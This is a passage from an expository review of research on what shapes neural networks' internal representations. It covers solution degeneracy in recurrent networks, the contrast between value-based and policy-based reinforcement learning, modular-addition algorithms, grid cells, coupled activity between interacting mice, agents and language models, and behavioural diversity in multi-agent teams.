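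Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the contravariance principle on 3,400 recurrent networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. The four tasks were remembering the latest signal on each channel, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating waves of a given frequency, and tracking position from speed and direction. They made the tasks harder mainly by adding channels or dimensions, and trained 50 networks in each condition. All networks trained on the same task had to reach the same target error.

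Networks trained on harder versions of the task had more similar dynamics. Lengthening the delay between pulses also made the dynamics more similar, as did requiring the networks to report the size of the difference as well as its sign. To measure similarity, a linear rule is fitted to how each network's activity changes from one moment to the next, and the rules are compared after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. The networks' weights, however, became less similar, perhaps because harder tasks moved them further from their random starting values.

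Huang and colleagues also compared the networks' representations using SVCCA, and these did not follow the same pattern as the dynamics. Their results therefore support the principle for how networks compute over time, but do not clearly support it for the representational similarity that Huh and colleagues predict.

Other experiments confirm that a task can have several quite different solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical training settings, even though their outputs on the training data were the same. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) deliberately searched for alternatives by training networks one after another on the same task. Its method penalizes each new network if a linear map can predict its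 activity from any earlier network's, which pushes it towards a different solution.

The resulting networks solved the same classic neuroscience tasks with a different geometry and encoded the relevant quantities less linearly. Ordinary solutions often hold information in stable patterns of activity, but these networks held it in patterns that changed over time. Some also performed better than ordinary solutions in difficult conditions outside their training range. The tasks therefore allow geometries that ordinary training had not produced.

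## The view that the learning method decides

If a task allows many geometries, something other than the task must determine which one a network learns. On the view that the learning method decides, the geometry depends on the learning objective, the architecture, the initial weights and the training settings. ResNet's distance from the transformers in the world-model experiments already suggested that architecture matters. A sharper test keeps the environment, the task and the body of the network the same and changes only how the agent learns. If two successful agents then differ as expected from their learning methods, the environment and the task cannot explain the difference.

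### One maze, two learning algorithms

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, ran this test in a simulated copy of a labyrinth that neuroscientists had used to study mice. Reaching the goal takes six choices between two branches. The agent sees the maze from above, can step up, down, left or right, and earns a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. One agent learned with DQN (deep Q-network), a standard value-based method, and the other with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Both networks had two convolutional layers followed by two layers of 128 units, and they differed only in their outputs. The DQN network outputs a Q-value for each action, while the PPO network outputs action probabilities and a prediction of future reward. Both agents learned to solve the maze consistently.

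The researchers compared grouping the maze's states by their best action with grouping states that are equivalent under a symmetry of the problem. They explain such a symmetry with a two-by-two grid, which is the same as the flat with a door between every two neighbouring rooms and a fridge in the northeast. Folding this flat along the diagonal from southwest to northeast puts the southeast room on the northwest room, and swaps north with east and south with west. Going north from the southeast room then corresponds to going east from the northwest room, and both lead to the fridge. All the other moves correspond in the same way.

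In general, a symmetry consists of a map g on states and a map h on actions that together leave the transitions and rewards unchanged:

$$P(s'\mid s,a) = P\big(g(s')\mid g(s),h(a)\big), \qquad r(s,a) = r\big(g(s),h(a)\big)$$

Merging each state with its mirror image gives a smaller version of the problem, called a homomorphic image, with three states here instead of four. Because a symmetry can rename actions, it can merge the southeast and northwest rooms, which bisimulation could not.

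The correct Q-values suggest why the two methods might treat these rooms differently. With a discount factor of 0.9, and with the robot staying where it is when it walks into a wall, they are:

| Room | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Northwest | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Both rooms have the same four values in a different order. Learning values therefore favors similar representations of the rooms, though not identical ones, since the network must still get the order right. Learning a policy favors separate representations, because the network must choose north in one room and east in the other. A policy network could instead merge its representations of the two south rooms, which share a best action.

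The trained agents matched these expectations. Halvagal and colleagues recorded the representation of every state, subtracted the mean, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs. In the DQN network, symmetric states had similar representations, while states that shared a best action did not. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern. In both cases, the pattern emerged before the agent's performance peaked.

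This contrast is meaningful because the two groupings mostly contained different pairs of states. Only 2.4 per cent of all pairs were symmetric, while 30 per cent shared a best action. Only about 5 per cent of the same-action pairs were also symmetric, so PPO's grouping by action cannot be a side effect of the symmetry.

DQN and PPO also differ in the data they learn from. DQN reuses stored experience, whereas PPO learns only from experience its current policy has just collected. To separate the effect of the data from that of the learning objective, the researchers trained a third agent with Deep SARSA, which learns Q-values as DQN does, but from the current policy's own actions. They used a smaller maze with four levels of choices, retrained DQN and PPO there, and gave the SARSA agent extra reward for moving closer to the goal. SARSA's network grouped symmetric states, as DQN's did, and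 grouped states only weakly by action. The learning objective is therefore the most likely cause of the difference between DQN's and PPO's representations.

The value-based agents may not represent the symmetry itself. Symmetric states always have the same best value, so a network that arranged states by value alone would also place them together. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that value and symmetry coincide in this maze. Comparing states that are equally far from the goal but not symmetric would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the objective determined which states the network represented as similar.

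PPO's result may also depend on how its two outputs share a network. Its predictions of future reward were less accurate than DQN's values, and Halvagal and colleagues think the policy's training signal dominated the shared layers. A version of PPO that gave more weight to predicting reward might arrange its states differently.

### Mirror images in other games

Few environments have symmetries that anyone can list exactly. For two other environments, Halvagal and colleagues compared states with their mirror images, which capture only part of the symmetry.

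In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. DQN and PPO each represented two states similarly if the method's policy chose the same action in both, so the two methods did not split as cleanly as they had in the maze. Only DQN represented mirrored states as more similar than random pairs, even though a pole leaning left and one leaning right generally require opposite actions.

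The researchers examined publicly available agents that others had trained to play the video game Pong. DQN represented a screen and its top-to-bottom mirror image as slightly more similar than a random pair of screens, but PPO did not. PPO grouped screens by action, but only in its last layers. The two methods differed in the same direction as in the maze, but the effect was much weaker.

They then tested whether these representations affect what an agent can learn next. They trained agents for 10 million steps on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong), replaced the output layer, and trained them for 20 million steps on another of the three. DQN's average final score was higher than without the earlier training in five of the six combinations, while PPO's was lower in five. DQN's scores also held up better when the researchers rotated the game images.

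Symmetry could explain this, but the individual results fit that explanation only loosely. Breakout and Space Invaders have the same left–right symmetry, while Pong is symmetric from top to bottom. DQN gained most when moving from Space Invaders to Breakout, and its Pong score halved after training on Space Invaders, from 11.8 to 5.9. Yet moving from Breakout to Space Invaders gained it only 0.01, while moving from Breakout to Pong gained it 0.91 despite the change of symmetry. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between the three runs of each combination. Halvagal and colleagues call the link a correlation and suggest training PPO to represent symmetric states alike, which would test whether its transfer improves.

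They also found that a fixed network can group the same states in more than one way. They described a small maze in six formats to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large language model, and asked it to find its way to a goal. In all six formats, the model's representations grouped places by the best next move. The representations grouped symmetric places clearly only when the description was a text drawing of the maze as a tree, and hardly at all when it was a shuffled list of connections. The weights were the same throughout, so the learning method cannot explain this difference.

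### Different runs of the same method

In the maze, either of two groupings could have been predicted, and the choice of algorithm determined which one appeared. Some of the variation between networks comes from details that nobody chose for their effect on representations, such as the random seed or the activation function.

*Agent Embeddings* (Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2019) compared small networks that play Cart-Pole. The team trained 74,000 such networks, fitted a generative model to their weights, and drew ten good and ten bad networks from it. The good ones kept the pole up for about 191 steps out of 200, and the bad ones for about 29. The good networks differed more from one another in their decisions than the bad ones did, but their hidden layers were somewhat more alike, with an average distance of 2.75 on the paper's measure, compared with 3.13 for the bad ones. The standard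 deviations were 1.96 and 1.7, so this is weak evidence that success makes hidden layers alike.

Recurrent networks provide much larger samples. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, which found that representations cluster by architecture, covers 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. The networks span every combination of four architectures, two activation functions (the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output), three sizes, and four strengths of penalty on large weights, with 30 random seeds per combination.

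*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* compares how the networks compute by looking at their fixed points. A fixed point is a pattern of activity that, once reached, stays the same until the input changes. One task was to remember the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels, which makes eight possible memories. The paper's example network stored them in eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between the corners routed the activity from one memory to another when a new signal arrived.

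The researchers turned each network's fixed points into a graph, with arrows for the routes between them, and found that the graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions, even though the geometry of the representations was not. When the task was to produce waves, networks of every architecture had one fixed point for each frequency, at the centre of a loop of activity. The agreement was weaker when networks had to add up one noisy signal while ignoring another. The arrangement of fixed points then depended on the activation function, and the gated architectures represented the sum along many directions of activity, while the simplest architecture used only one.

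So the networks shared a way of computing but not a geometry. This is some evidence that the task determines how a network computes, but two facts weaken it. The analysis left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points (under 10 per cent of the networks), which are the most likely to work differently. Also, all the networks had learned by the same general procedure. The deliberately different networks in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* used no fixed points for memory. It seems that ordinary training favours the shared fixed points and that the tasks do not require them.

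Ordinary training doesn't always lead to a single solution either. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, the qualitatively different networks fell into a handful of classes, and a network's class could be partly predicted from its activity on the training inputs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) likewise reports several internal structures for a single task and loss. The relative independence of the units that produce the slow theta rhythm was largely the same from run to run, but studying one network would not have shown which features would recur.

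Huang and colleagues measured what widens or narrows this range. They made tasks harder and varied three aspects of the learner: the strength of feature learning, the number of units, and the use of penalties that favoured sparse weights or weights with a simple low-rank structure. The strength of feature learning, which they could adjust with a single setting, is how far training changes a network's internal features. A "lazy" network keeps its random initial features almost unchanged and mainly learns how to combine them, while a "rich" network reshapes them to suit the task. To measure behaviour outside the training range, they doubled the length of the trials or of the delays within them.

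| Change to the learner | Dynamics across seeds | Weights across seeds | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| More units | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Sparse or low-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The first row makes sense if lazy networks keep the random features they started with, so the differences between them persist through training. Rich networks move further from their starting weights but develop similar dynamics. The paper attributes their less consistent behaviour on longer trials partly to overfitting, or adapting too closely to the training data.

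Under standard settings, adding units to a network also weakens its feature learning, which can make the dynamics of different networks less alike. Huang and colleagues found that larger networks had more similar dynamics only when the strength of feature learning was held constant. As with task difficulty, the effects of size on dynamics did not carry over cleanly to the networks' representations.

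### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Because the problem is simple, researchers can work out the algorithm a trained network uses. In one well-known analysis, networks used the clock algorithm, which places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a clock with 12 numbers, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The sum is 420 degrees, which is the same angle as 60 degrees, the position of 2.

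*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks with a similar structure that tend to use another method. They also place the numbers on a circle, but they take the midpoint between the two points instead of adding the angles. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies at 210 degrees. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies at 30 degrees, in the opposite direction. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on this one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line, like the cuts in a pizza. The method fails if the two numbers are opposite each other. For 10 and 4, the midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A single circle is therefore not enough, and the networks often run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

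The algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. In transformers, attention sets how much each input contributes to the next layer, and that amount can be fixed or depend on the inputs. As the strength of attention and the width of the network vary, the learned algorithm switches sharply between the clock and the pizza. This is close to an ideal example for the learning-method view because the task is completely specified, every network solves it, and changing a design setting changes the algorithm used.

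*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes that these are two algorithms. Its argument builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders together can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the trained networks, a group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. In a pizza network that added numbers modulo 59, one group responded to numbers about 59/15 = 3.93 apart, so a unit active for one number was also active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Other groups have different spacings, and only the right answer fits them all. The paper finds this approximate version of the theorem in both kinds of network. It also finds that the pizza network's units look the same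 as simpler ones after a suitable relabelling of the inputs.

Both descriptions can be correct because they are at different levels of detail. The networks share a strategy of combining several partial answers, but they compute each partial answer differently. Whether they are alike depends on how much detail one ignores, as it did with the similarity measures. A shared strategy also does not guarantee that one network could use the other's intermediate activity. In a pizza network, the midpoint moves closer to the centre as the two numbers move apart on the circle, and a later layer trained on a clock network would not have been trained to handle that.

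### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons, first found in rats, that become active when an animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced points, which form a triangular lattice over the floor. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a recurrent network to track position from speed and turning. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns, and a reinforcement learning agent that used this network learned to take shortcuts. This looked like strong evidence that the environment and the task determine the representation, because an animal's brain and an artificial network had developed the same unusual code for space.

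Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged this interpretation in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained networks with thousands of combinations of settings and found that almost all learned to track position but few developed grids. How the researchers encoded position in the training targets mattered most. Grids rarely developed in networks trained to output plain coordinates, but could develop in those trained to imitate simulated "place cells", each active around one location, if the cells' activity had a particular shape, such as a peak surrounded by a ring of suppression.

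Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (2022) that their mathematical theory predicts which targets and settings lead to grids, so failures under other settings are expected. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that this supports their own point, because the necessary choices have nothing to do with tracking position. They also argued that the theory only sometimes matches trained networks.

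Both sides agree that keeping track of position is not enough to produce grid cells, and that the form of the target matters. They disagree about whether the targets that work are a reasonable model of what the brain learns from or a way of building in the result. The networks with grids and those without had the same environment and the same need to know their position, so the case supports the view that the learning method decides, provided the encoding of the target is treated as part of the learning objective. Banino and colleagues' own result also supports this view, because their grids depended on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training.

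### The same function with almost any representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out exactly how much freedom a network has when its function is fixed. They study networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, which compute

$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x, \qquad h = W_1 x$$

where h is the hidden representation. As in any network, the second layer can undo an invertible linear change to h. If the hidden layer has spare units, or the input contains information that the task doesn't need, there is even more freedom.

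Researchers took a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy and chose weights that made its hidden representations of the items form the outline of an elephant, while keeping its outputs exactly right. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) of such a network gives no information about the hierarchy. When the weights of two networks drifted at random among values that solved their tasks, the RSA score between the networks fluctuated unpredictably, even if both computed the same function.

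Some further requirement must therefore explain why trained networks usually reflect the structure of their tasks. Suppose a two-layer network receives two signals, "east" and "north", and must pass both on unchanged. The plain solution multiplies each signal by 1 in both layers. A stretched solution multiplies "east" by 4 in the first layer and by ¼ in the second. Its output is the same as the plain solution's, but its internal geometry is the same as agent C's in the four-room example.

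One candidate requirement is robustness to noise in the input. Noise added to x passes through the product W₂W₁, which is identical in the two solutions, so both suffer equally. Noise in the weights is different. If the noise in each layer is scaled suitably, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 + c\Big)$$

where P is the number of inputs, X contains the inputs, and c is the same for every solution. With one example of each signal, the plain solution gives 2 + 2 = 4 for the two squared terms. The stretched solution gives 17 + 1.06 = 18.06. A network whose weights are noisy therefore does better without the stretch. Minimising the total squared size of the weights rules it out for the same reason, since 4² + (¼)² is much more than 1² + 1².

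Braun and colleagues prove that each of these requirements fixes the hidden geometry up to rotation and reflection. For solutions that are robust to noise in the weights, it depends only on the outputs:

$$HH^{\top} = (\hat Y\hat Y^{\top})^{1/2}$$

Here H and Ŷ contain the hidden representations and the outputs, with one row per input, so items with similar outputs also have similar representations. Minimal weights give a slightly different geometry, which also reflects how similar the inputs are. The two geometries are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, two networks can compute the same function and still have different geometries, even though the data fully determine each one.

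Good performance on new data does not help determine the geometry of the representations. The researchers show that some of the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset still have arbitrary hidden representations. Two agents that generalise equally well could therefore differ internally as much as two that merely fit their training data.

These proofs cover only linear networks, but the same freedom exists in nonlinear ones. The researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it so that its hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its answers on any of the training set. They also rescaled units, duplicated them, or added useless ones without changing the network's function. When noise was added to the weights, all the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the original, though duplication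 did less harm because the copies averaged out some of the noise.

The results explain similarity as well as difference. If two networks have learned the same function and training favoured small weights in both, the preference for small weights may be why their geometry is similar. That preference is close to the one for simplicity, which Huh and colleagues list as their third cause of convergence.

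Researchers don't yet know how orderly the representations produced by ordinary training are. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each generate one image, such as a skull or a butterfly. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by picking the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to reproduce the same images. The two kinds of network produced nearly identical images but represented them differently. In the bred networks, separate parts handled meaningful features, so changing one weight could open the skull's mouth or alter its symmetry. In the trained networks, information about these features was split up and mixed with unrelated information, which the paper calls a fractured entangled representation.

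Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same defect and that it limits their ability to generalise and keep learning. Their evidence comes from very small networks that each reproduce a single image, an extremely narrow task, and training on many tasks may do more to keep features separate. The bred networks had also produced many earlier images before the final one, so they differed in training history as well as search method.

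## The view that interaction decides: agents that act together

When two robots learn in the same flat at the same time, each becomes part of the other's environment. For the pair that earn a reward only by ending up in the same room, the transition probabilities that the first robot faces include the second robot's policy:

$$P(s'\mid s,a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$$

Here s is the pair of rooms the robots are in, a₁ and a₂ are their actions, and π₂ is the second robot's policy. When the second robot's policy changes, the first robot faces different probabilities, even though the flat has not changed. On the view that interaction decides, this dependence shapes the robots' representations in ways that the flat alone would not. It could make the representations more alike, because each robot now has a reason to keep track of both robots, or less alike, because the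 robots may do better if they divide the work.

### Coupled activity and similar codes

Similarity scores such as CKA compare two networks on the same inputs. Studies of interacting agents often compare the agents at the same moments, when each may be receiving a different input. This tests whether their activity is coupled, meaning that it rises and falls together. Two agents can have coupled activity without similar internal representations, and vice versa.

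Suppose two robots move through the flat as in the table below. The first has a unit that is active (1) in the east rooms and inactive (0) in the west rooms. The second robot's unit might also distinguish east from west, or it might distinguish north from south.

| Moment | First robot is in | Second robot is in | First robot's unit | Second robot's unit, if it tracks east | Second robot's unit, if it tracks north |
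|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Southwest | Southwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Southeast | Northwest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Northwest | Southeast | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Northeast | Northeast | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both units track east, the robots have identical codes and linear CKA over the four rooms is 1, but the correlation between their activity over the four moments is 0. If the second robot's unit tracks north instead, CKA over the rooms is 0, but the correlation over time is 1 because the second robot is on the north side whenever the first is on the east side.

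### Recordings from pairs of mice

Neuroscientists call coupled brain activity between interacting people or animals inter-brain synchrony. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) looked for it in both mice and artificial agents in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*. They used miniature microscopes to record from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in social behaviour, in pairs of mice that were strangers. An opaque divider separated them for the first ten minutes, and they then interacted freely for 20 minutes. The researchers recorded 9,006 glutamatergic neurons, the majority type in the cortex, from 13 pairs. They recorded 3,331 GABAergic neurons, which mostly inhibit other cells, from another 14 pairs.

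Let X and Y be the two animals' tables, with one row per moment and one column per neuron. The researchers rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then looked for the weighted sum of each animal's neurons that gave the greatest covariance between the two:

$$(w_1, v_1) = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=\lVert v\rVert=1} \operatorname{cov}(Xw, Yv)$$

The method, partial least squares correlation, then finds further pairs of sums, each at right angles to those already found. It resembles CCA but maximises covariance instead of correlation, so it favours patterns that make up a large part of each animal's activity.

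To estimate how closely patterns match by chance, the researchers shifted one animal's recording in time relative to the other's by 10,000 random amounts. They counted a pattern as shared only if its covariance and its correlation both exceeded 97.5 per cent of the values from the shifted recordings. Together, the shared patterns form the shared subspace, and activity at right angles to it is unique to one animal.

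The shared subspace accounted for about 30 per cent of the variance in the activity of GABAergic neurons and about 5 per cent in that of glutamatergic neurons. The researchers found no significant shared patterns when the divider was in place. The average activity of mice from different pairs was not significantly correlated.

Pairs of animals that spent more time attacking had larger shared subspaces in their GABAergic neurons, so coupled activity does not indicate cooperation. The animals had only just met, so coupling does not require a history of learning together either.

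### An explorer and a chaser

The artificial agents moved in pairs, an explorer and a chaser, on a 10 by 10 grid. The explorer's goal was to visit new tiles, and the chaser's was to block the explorer by colliding with it. Each agent observed its own position, and the other's when it was within a 7 by 7 field of view. Each had a recurrent network of 256 units and shared no weights with the other. Zhang, Phi and colleagues trained ten of these pairs from different seeds with PPO, for 20,000 rounds of 4,000 steps. They also trained ten "non-social" pairs, which received no reward for collisions and could not see each other.

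Chasers in the social version learned to follow the explorer and keep it in view. The researchers then applied the mouse analysis to the agents' units, excluding episodes where an agent got stuck. The social pairs had significantly more shared patterns than the non-social ones, and their strongest pattern was more closely correlated. The effect also appeared in three other games: one rewarded both agents for contact, one let each take coins at the other's expense, and a visually richer one involved gathering and capturing.

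A classifier could detect from a social agent's activity when a collision happened and whether the partner was approaching or escaping. It could not do this with non-social agents. The chaser's network represented its partner's behaviour more strongly than the explorer's did, and this difference persisted when the researchers changed the reward values. The two agents' activity was therefore coupled, but their networks represented the same information with different strength.

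### Common input and matched behaviour

Two networks can have correlated activity without influencing each other. If a doorbell rings in the flat and each robot has a unit that responds to sound, activity in both units will rise together. Shifting one recording in time does not reveal this shared cause, because the shift also removes the correlation the doorbell produced, and the original correlation still looks significant by comparison. Matched behaviour causes a similar problem, since two robots that turn at the same moment will have correlated movement signals.

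In the mice, the divider deals with part of the first problem, because noises in the room could still reach both animals while they were separated, but no significant shared patterns appeared. To check for matched behaviour, the researchers tracked 75 features of posture and movement. Coordinated movements accounted for only 9 per cent of the variance in behaviour. The two animals' behaviour together explained about 28 per cent of the variance in the shared subspace of GABAergic neurons. A fifth of that explained variance came from movements by the partner that were not coordinated with the mouse's own. So the shared activity partly reflects what the other mouse is doing, but the tracked behaviour does not explain most of it.

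Zhang, Phi and colleagues gave non-social pairs of artificial agents either the same view of each other that social pairs had or a view of the whole arena. These non-social pairs had almost no shared patterns. The researchers also report that identical actions did not explain the shared patterns in social pairs, and conclude that shared dynamics arise mainly from social interaction.

The control shows that receiving a common input is not enough to produce similar representations. But an agent whose reward doesn't depend on its partner gains little from using the partner's position, whereas the chaser and the explorer both need the distance between them. When they can see each other, their inputs contain the same two positions in swapped order. Each network could compute the distance independently, and activity in both would then rise and fall with it. The social and non-social pairs also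 had different rewards, so they differed in task as much as in interaction. Training a chaser against an explorer that replays recorded moves would help separate the two effects.

### Removing the shared activity

The researchers could also do something in the agents that is very hard to do in animals, which is to delete the shared patterns and watch what happens. If the columns of P are the ten strongest shared directions in the chaser's network, and h is its activity, the altered chaser chooses its action from

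$$h' = (I - PP^{\top})\,h$$

This chaser collided with the explorer significantly less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. As a control, the researchers removed 25 random components from outside the shared subspace that accounted for about as much variance, and social behaviour did not fall significantly.

This is good evidence that the chaser needs whatever information those ten directions contain, but weaker evidence that its activity needs to be correlated with the explorer's. The shared directions carry a lot of information about the explorer, and a chaser that has lost track of the explorer will chase badly regardless of the activity in the explorer's network. The control does not rule out this explanation, because it removes random activity rather than information about the explorer. A stricter control would remove directions that encode the explorer's position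 equally well but are less correlated with the explorer's activity, if such directions exist.

### Synchrony between language models

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, applied the same idea to conversations. They paired six open models from the Mistral and Llama families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in all 21 possible combinations, including each model with a copy of itself. Each pair played characters with private goals in 450 scenarios. In one, a seller wants about $26.50 or more for a leather loveseat, and the buyer hopes to pay no more than $46.

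At every turn, the researchers recorded each model's activity at the end of its prompt, just before it replied. They fitted a linear map to predict one model's activity from its partner's activity on the preceding turn, and scored the map by the share of variance it explained in conversations it had not been fitted to. For each layer, they kept only the score for the layer it predicted best in the other model. They set negative scores to zero and averaged over layers and both directions of prediction.

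In one control, a passive model read the same background and conversation but was not told to reply. In the other, the researchers paired each model's activity with its partner's from a later turn. Synchrony was significantly lower with the passive reader and fell sharply with the delay, so a fixed resemblance between the two models cannot explain the synchrony.

The scores also illustrate that more similar codes do not always come with more closely coupled activity. One Mistral model scored 0.46 with a copy of itself and 0.55 with a Llama model, although two copies necessarily have the same code for the same input. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of codes instead. They computed CKA for 276 pairs of language models by giving both models in each pair the same texts, separately from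 any interaction. The later discussion of working together covers what those CKA scores predict about cooperation.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that synchrony emerges because each model implicitly represents its partner's state of mind or predicts what the partner will do. A simpler possibility is that a model's activity just before it replies contains information about the words it is about to produce, which its partner then reads. This explanation predicts the results of both controls, because a passive reader isn't about to produce any words, and after a delay more text has come in between. In another experiment, the models labelled their own emotions without showing each other the labels, and a partner's activity predicted the labels better than chance. But the visible text could have revealed the emotions.

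Pairs with higher synchrony also did better in the scenarios, as judged by another language model, with correlations of 0.88 for Mistral pairs, 0.89 for mixed pairs and 0.99 for Llama pairs. Newer models did better on both synchrony and the scenarios, so the researchers controlled for each model's ability to follow instructions, and the correlations fell to 0.81, 0.71 and 0.27. They describe the remaining relationship as significant, but 0.27 across six Llama pairs is indistinguishable from chance. They acknowledge that showing that synchrony plays a causal role would require experiments that intervene on the models.

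These models' weights didn't change during the conversations, so the synchrony shows only that two trained networks influence each other while they talk, not that interaction makes representations converge.

### Similarity built in by shared weights

Teams of reinforcement learning agents also often consist of copies. Under parameter sharing, one network controls every member of the team and learns from all their experience, which usually makes training more efficient. Two robots that run on the same network represent the same observation identically, so the CKA between them is 1 before training starts. Their similarity is therefore not evidence that interaction makes representations converge.

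Sharing weights does not force teammates to behave alike in every case. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a common remedy called agent indication, which attaches a label for the agent to each observation. They prove that a single policy can then reproduce any set of individual policies:

$$\pi\big((o,i),a\big) = \pi_i(o,a)$$

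where o is the observation and i is the agent's label. In principle, one network can therefore drive a goalkeeper and a striker.

Even so, much of the similarity still comes from the shared weights. If the label enters the first layer as extra inputs, the summed inputs to that layer are Wo + uᵢ, where uᵢ is a constant for each agent. CKA ignores constant shifts, so the two agents' sums have a CKA of exactly 1 regardless of training. Differences can appear only after the nonlinearity. To learn whether interaction makes agents alike, researchers need teammates with separate weights, as in the explorer–chaser experiment.

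### What pulls teammates apart

Joint training can easily make agents with separate weights less alike. If one robot tidies the south rooms and the other the north rooms, their habits can lead them to represent the flat differently, as in the co-occurrence argument. Different sensors would have a similar effect. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts such differences between agents into five types and measures the distance between agents to guide how they share weights.

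A shared reward can also favour specialisation. Suppose two robots start in the same room, receive the same observation, and earn a reward only if one ends up at the fridge and the other at the sofa. If both follow the same policy and choose the fridge with probability p, independently of each other, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If one always goes to the fridge and the other to the sofa, they always succeed. This task therefore rewards different behaviour without the explicit bonus that some training methods add.

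*System Neural Diversity* (2023) proposes a way to measure how far teammates have separated. Networks with different weights can behave identically, so the measure looks only at what each agent would do if it received the same observation:

$$\mathrm{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)\,|O|}\sum_{i<j}\sum_{o\in O} W_2\big(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o)\big)$$

where n is the number of agents, O is a set of observations, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of actions. If the distributions have the same shape and spread, W₂ is just the distance between their averages. Suppose three players in the same spot would push towards their own goal with average forces of 0, 0 and 3. The distances between pairs are 0, 3 and 3, so the diversity is 2.

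*Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the measure to set a team's diversity during training. Each policy is the sum of a shared part and an individual deviation, and training rescales the deviations until the diversity matches a target. To reduce the diversity of the team above from 2 to 0.2, the method would multiply every deviation by 0.1.

In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) used this method to train football teams of physically identical players with a shared reward. Players in teams with zero diversity had to respond identically to identical observations, and they often all chased the ball. Teams with some diversity learned to pass. In the five-a-side version without kicking, they scored in nearly every match against the hand-designed opponents, for an average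 score of about 1, compared with 0.75 for teams with zero diversity. One player became a goalkeeper and stayed near its own goal, acting differently from how its teammates would have acted in its place.

More diversity was not always better. In the two-a-side version without kicking, a diversity target of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. Teams with no limit on diversity became very diverse, and in the five-a-side version with kicking they failed to learn the task. Bettini and colleagues think these teams miss the benefit of sharing skills that every player needs, such as dribbling.

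The best diverse team then played the best zero-diversity team 10,000 times and won 50.6 per cent of the matches. The rest include both draws and losses, so the win rate doesn't show the margin between the teams, but the diverse team also had more possession and spent more time in the opponents' half. The zero-diversity team may have been at an unusual disadvantage, because its players shared one policy and had no labels that would let it assign them different roles.

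These results show that joint training can produce different behaviour in identical bodies, but not how much the players' representations differ. A goalkeeper and a striker could have the same internal map of the pitch and use it differently in their final layers. The players in these teams also shared part of their policies by design.

Few studies directly compare the representations of teammates with separate weights. Researchers could do so with the existing ten explorer–chaser pairs by showing every agent the same set of positions and computing CKA between each chaser and each explorer. This would give 10 combinations that trained together and 90 that did not. If partners scored higher than the other combinations, their shared history would explain the difference, since the grid, roles and learning method are the same in all 100. If they scored no higher, partners' activity could still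 be coupled whenever they met.

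## The view that interaction decides: agents that learn to communicate

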